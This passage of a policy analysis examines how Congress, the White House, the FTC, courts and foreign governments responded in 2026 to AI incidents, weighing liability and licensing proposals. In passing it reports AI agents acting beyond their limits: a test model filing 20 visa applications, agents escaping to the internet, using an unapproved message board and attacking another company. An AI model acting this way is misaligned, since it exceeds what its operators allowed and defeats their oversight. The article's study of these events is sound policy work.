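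Time was also short. By 16 September, the window for passing anything before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On 29 September, 19 days after the report of momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Some senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use it for a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their models. A single Republican objection stopped Mark Warner's safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bills were still in committee when Newsweek published *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With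 New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), about the Congress that convenes in January.

### The White House changes its tone

In mid-September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risk to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China (ABC News). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. About two weeks later, he signed an accord with AI executives that he called "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

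The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Nothing in it is legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

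To carry out the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explains that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. American nuclear utilities did this successfully after Three Mile Island, but their institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. The AI companies' body would have no such regulator.

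On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Nobody processed the applications. The next day the task force declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. But it named no penalty, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

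Kahn (2026) judged, in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, that this was the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on the labs. The visa applications did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but the victim was the federal government. It also mattered that the labs had just signed an accord with Trump and that the government now had the task force to respond, whereas in July it had no such office.

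At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, rejects calls for a slowdown.

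The next day three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Attacks in which an outsider manipulates the model don't count, because a person caused them. The guidance defines a near miss separately. It asks labs to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

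OpenAI's agents would have met this definition as soon as they got online in May, two months before they attacked another company. The definition fits this case much better than SB 53's does, but following it is voluntary.

To encourage labs to report serious incidents, the task force urged agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they disclosed them, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. Hoefer explains that a government might want this because an honest report records what failed and what engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. The nuclear utilities dealt with the same problem by keeping their safety ratings from the public. The task force also discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks on them, while the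 law behind voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without waiting for Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

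The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a lab falsely told customers that it tested its models in secure isolation, the agency could call the statement deceptive. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can negotiate an order that commonly lasts 20 years and may require regular outside audits. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

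That makes the FTC the federal agency most likely to change what a lab does, though perhaps not soon. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that reportedly urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report incidents.

| Federal action | Date (2026) | Binding duty on labs by early December? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early access to models | 2 June | No |
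| Sanders's threat of Senate action | 10 August | No |
| Safety bills in Congress | September onwards | No |
| Accord with six companies | 29 September | No |
| White House demand for incident reports | 9 October | Officials said so, but named no penalty |
| Guidance on control incidents | 16 October | No |
| FTC subpoenas and demands for testimony | Summer to October | Yes, but only for the recipients, and only to supply information |
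| Advice to limit liability for companies that report | November | No |

### Amodei's proposal

In November, Dario Amodei used the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* to describe the law he wanted. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

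The power to block training would resemble the FDA's power to halt a gene therapy trial, and it would cover research models that the public never sees. The waiting period addresses Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development. Suppose a lab finishes a much stronger model every 180 days and immediately uses it to help develop the next one. If work stopped during the wait, each cycle would take 240 to 270 days, a third to a half longer. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model.

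Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, since Anthropic already does much of what the law would require and has the staff to deal with regulators. A challenger would have to develop the same practices and hire similar staff while trying to catch up. But rules that apply only to frontier labs would spare most start-ups, and the waiting period would hurt the leading lab most, probably Anthropic, because rivals could catch up while it waited. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the assessments and the blocking power than against the wait. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by giving the blocking power to an agency that doesn't depend on the labs for expertise, though such an agency would be hard to staff.

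### Making labs pay

Others would rather make labs pay for harm than have officials approve their plans. Kahn explains that under strict liability, the owner of a tiger must compensate anyone it hurts, even if the owner was careful. Under negligence, the more common rule, a victim has to prove carelessness. That is hard with frontier AI because nobody has established what a careful lab does.

Suppose a hacking test has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage to other companies, so the expected damage is $2 million. Better monitoring that costs $500,000 would halve the risk. A strictly liable lab would pay for the monitoring, because it saves $1 million in expected damages. A lab liable only for negligence might skip it and hope to persuade a court that its existing precautions were reasonable.

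Strict liability would probably have made little difference to the break-in, since the measurable damage was small. In a catastrophe, a lab cannot pay more than it is worth, so damage beyond that amount adds nothing to the deterrent. The Price-Anderson Act dealt with a similar limit in nuclear power by spreading the cost among reactor owners.

Kahn names other drawbacks. Strict liability could discourage companies from releasing open models, whose makers can't control what people do with them. It might also lead labs to compete with their own customers, presumably because a lab that must pay for every misuse of its model would rather run the product itself.

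Criminal law fits even less well, because the main federal hacking law requires intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, Americans would probably call it espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cited as evidence the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings had helped the companies look responsible in September.

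The suit is unlikely to succeed. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, although the state's highest court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. Persuading a judge to stop an industry over harm that has not happened yet would be much harder. By early December the case was three weeks old and had not stopped any training. It could still matter if it gets far enough that the companies must hand over internal documents.

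### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union had the strongest powers over frontier labs and needed no new law to use them. From August the Commission could demand information about a model, order changes and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue. These powers predate the break-in, so they were not a response to it. European politics had been moving towards lighter rules. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months.

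Britain relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, although the Labour government had promised in 2024 to impose binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ofcom could investigate Grok quickly in January because Parliament had already given it power over illegal content online, but Ofcom had no comparable power over an AI model that escaped from a test.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. The rules exclude a company's internal research, so a Chinese lab whose model escaped during a test might have no more to report under them than OpenAI had under California's rules.

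On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. That could close the gap if "whole life" includes training. The same month an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may well refer to the American incidents. But the essay has no legal force, and China has strong reasons to keep its companies competitive.

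### Whether fear of China blocks a law

American opponents of a slowdown often point to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make America lose its edge (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Amodei also cites authoritarian rivals as a reason not to pause. Both are arguments against a pause, but most of the bills in Congress would not have imposed one.

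Fear of China can't fully explain why the proposed rules failed, because modest ones failed too. A duty to report an escaped model, for example, takes a few days of someone's time and gives China no obvious advantage. Some of the strongest proposals came from Republicans such as Josh Hawley, who is himself concerned about China. An approaching election and disagreements over state laws also hindered the senators' talks, and Trump opposed restrictions in general.

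China probably matters most to rules that would slow labs down, including Amodei's waiting period and the power to block training. To pass them, Congress would need some reason to believe that Chinese labs would not take the lead. China's statements in November make that slightly easier to argue. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so a warning meant only to slow the Americans down would be less likely to appear there. But a sceptical senator would want inspections, and neither country has agreed to any. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed talks with China among the task force's priorities.

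### Did a policy window open?

By mid-September Congress had a recognised problem and workable proposals, but it lacked political will, the third thing a policy window needs. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on theirs. But the president opposed new restrictions, and Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch on 15 September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that none of three prominent bills had a date for a vote.

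So a window for federal legislation never fully opened in 2026. A smaller one opened for the executive branch in October, and officials used it to issue guidance and a demand, which they could do on their own authority. Timing also made Congress less likely to act on the break-in. OpenAI disclosed it shortly before the August recess, in an election year, and the senators began their September push only after Coxon resigned.

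Many of the available proposals would also have done little about what went wrong at OpenAI:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely effect on the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Large developers publish safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years | Small, since OpenAI had published a framework in May |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A kill switch, and federal power to order a shutdown | Small, since OpenAI could already stop the test but saw no need |
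| Kennedy's bill | A kill switch under the company's control | Small, for the same reason |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced models, including for loss of control | Possibly large, if testing came before a lab used a model internally |
| OpenAI's request to California | Monitoring during training and evaluation | Probably large, since OpenAI had not monitored its hacking tests |

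A duty to report near misses might also have helped. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a research group, had recommended one. When OpenAI's staff found agents using an unapproved message board in May, someone would have had to decide whether the discovery was reportable, and might have asked what else the agents were doing. Such a duty would also impose little burden, and Congress could create it without settling how dangerous AI is.

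Advocates may get another chance in early 2027. The new Congress convenes in January, and the task force's 120 days end on 12 February. According to an Axios report relayed by Kahn, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had also privately begun planning for the political backlash after a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water.
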